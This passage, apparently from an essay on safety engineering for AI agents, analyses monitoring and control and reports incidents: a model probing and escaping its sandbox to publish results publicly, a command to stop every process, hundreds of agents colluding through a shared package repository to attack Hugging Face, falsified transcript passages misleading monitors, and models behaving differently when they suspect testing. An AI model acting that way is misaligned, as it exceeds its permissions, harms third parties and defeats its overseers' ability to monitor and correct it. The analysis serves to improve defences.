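Even accurate correlations between pairs of validators may not reveal how often the whole panel fails together, which a company needs to know. Suppose each of seven validators misses 10% of unsafe changes, 1% of unsafe changes mislead all seven, and their other misses are independent. The correlation between any two validators is only about 0.09, but all seven fail together on at least one unsafe change in 100. If all their misses were independent, they would fail together on only one in ten million.

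### Sequences of actions

A panel that examines one proposal at a time can still miss a plan spread over many steps that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model built to work unattended for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model was told to post some results only to an internal chat. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up at such barriers.

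OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and assesses what it is leading to. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also changed the model's training, and when it replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards together caught considerably more misconduct. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of these cases, though, the model had issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, and little happened only because the command timed out.

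The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tried to reduce needless interruptions. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these interruptions occurred, so outsiders can't judge how much useful work the monitor prevents.

Reading everything one agent does is not enough when agents work together. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills, each supposedly isolated from the rest. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a package repository that they all used to install software. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were carrying out the attack,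 according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The repository was the kind of shared resource that a dependent-failure analysis is meant to find. Its designers had not intended it to carry messages, but agents could leave things there that other agents could read. A monitor could detect the cooperation only by comparing the records of many agents or by watching the repository itself. Both require a view of the whole system, which is closer to Schirmer and colleagues' operation level than to a check on one aircraft.

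Agents can also mislead a monitor. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The principle of non-interference therefore applies to records too. The company's own servers should write the log, somewhere the agent has no permission to edit.

The volume of material made analysis difficult even after the incident. METR received about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the work to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Its account of the incident therefore depends partly on the same kind of AI review that OpenAI now uses for monitoring.

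### Minutes and commands

Monitoring for software agents also has time limits, but they are longer than those for robots. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is also moving towards reviewing its most advanced training runs and internal coding work at least every 30 minutes.

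Together, these limits allow up to 90 minutes between a harmful step and a pause. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds can issue 540 in that time. That delay may be acceptable for an attack that takes days, but preventing the deletion of a backup requires the monitor to approve the command before it runs. He and Yu's panels typically took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, which is slow for a car but makes little difference when an agent is about to delete a folder.

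Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the July attack under the new monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay shows that the system could have caught this attack, but it is weaker evidence about future attacks because OpenAI designed the system after studying this one. An incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

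Monitoring requires additional computing even when it interrupts nothing. Help Net Security puts this at an estimated 20% of the amount being monitored. Needless rejections also create work for people. If the company's maintenance agent proposes 200 safe changes a day, a panel that rejects 3.1% of them blocks about six, and someone has to look at each.

### Where the engineering methods stop working

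The guarantees for robots depend on a physical state. An engineer can calculate how far a robot travels before it stops, and no command to the motors can make it travel further. A software agent has no equivalent of speed or braking distance. One command can delete a file or a whole database, with no intermediate state before the deletion. The company therefore can't surround the catastrophic states with a region of warning states, as SMOF requires, or calculate the recovery region that Simplex needs.

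Masson could list the critical hazards of the airport robot, but nobody can make a comparable list for an agent that can write and run any program. The company can instead list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. Financial Express reports that in AISI's simulated attacks, stating explicitly that anything not listed was forbidden substantially reduced the misconduct. But a strict list makes the agent less useful, because people use agents largely for work whose steps they can't list in advance.

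Testing is also less informative for language models than for a brake, which works the same way on a test track as on the road. Language models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI found such remarks in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, according to Exame. In real coding sessions, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the monitor's coverage in tests may not hold in real use.

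Pausing is usually a good safe state for software, because an agent that issues no commands does no further harm. But an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so the company needs a way to finish or reverse the work. The company can also restore an earlier copy, which isn't possible with robots. This recovers a deleted folder if the agent couldn't delete the copy too, but it doesn't undo a leak of customer records.

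Separation carries over best where the rule is simple. A gate that holds the only credentials for changing the servers still works when the agent's reasoning is wrong, as does a network with no outside connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now considers it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access, and that it no longer relies on sandboxing alone. A rule such as "no traffic leaves this network" is simple enough that engineers might hope to use Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a monitor that may be perfect. But the barrier is only as simple as the network it encloses, and the model that reached the internet in September did so because the system that looks up internet addresses was misconfigured.
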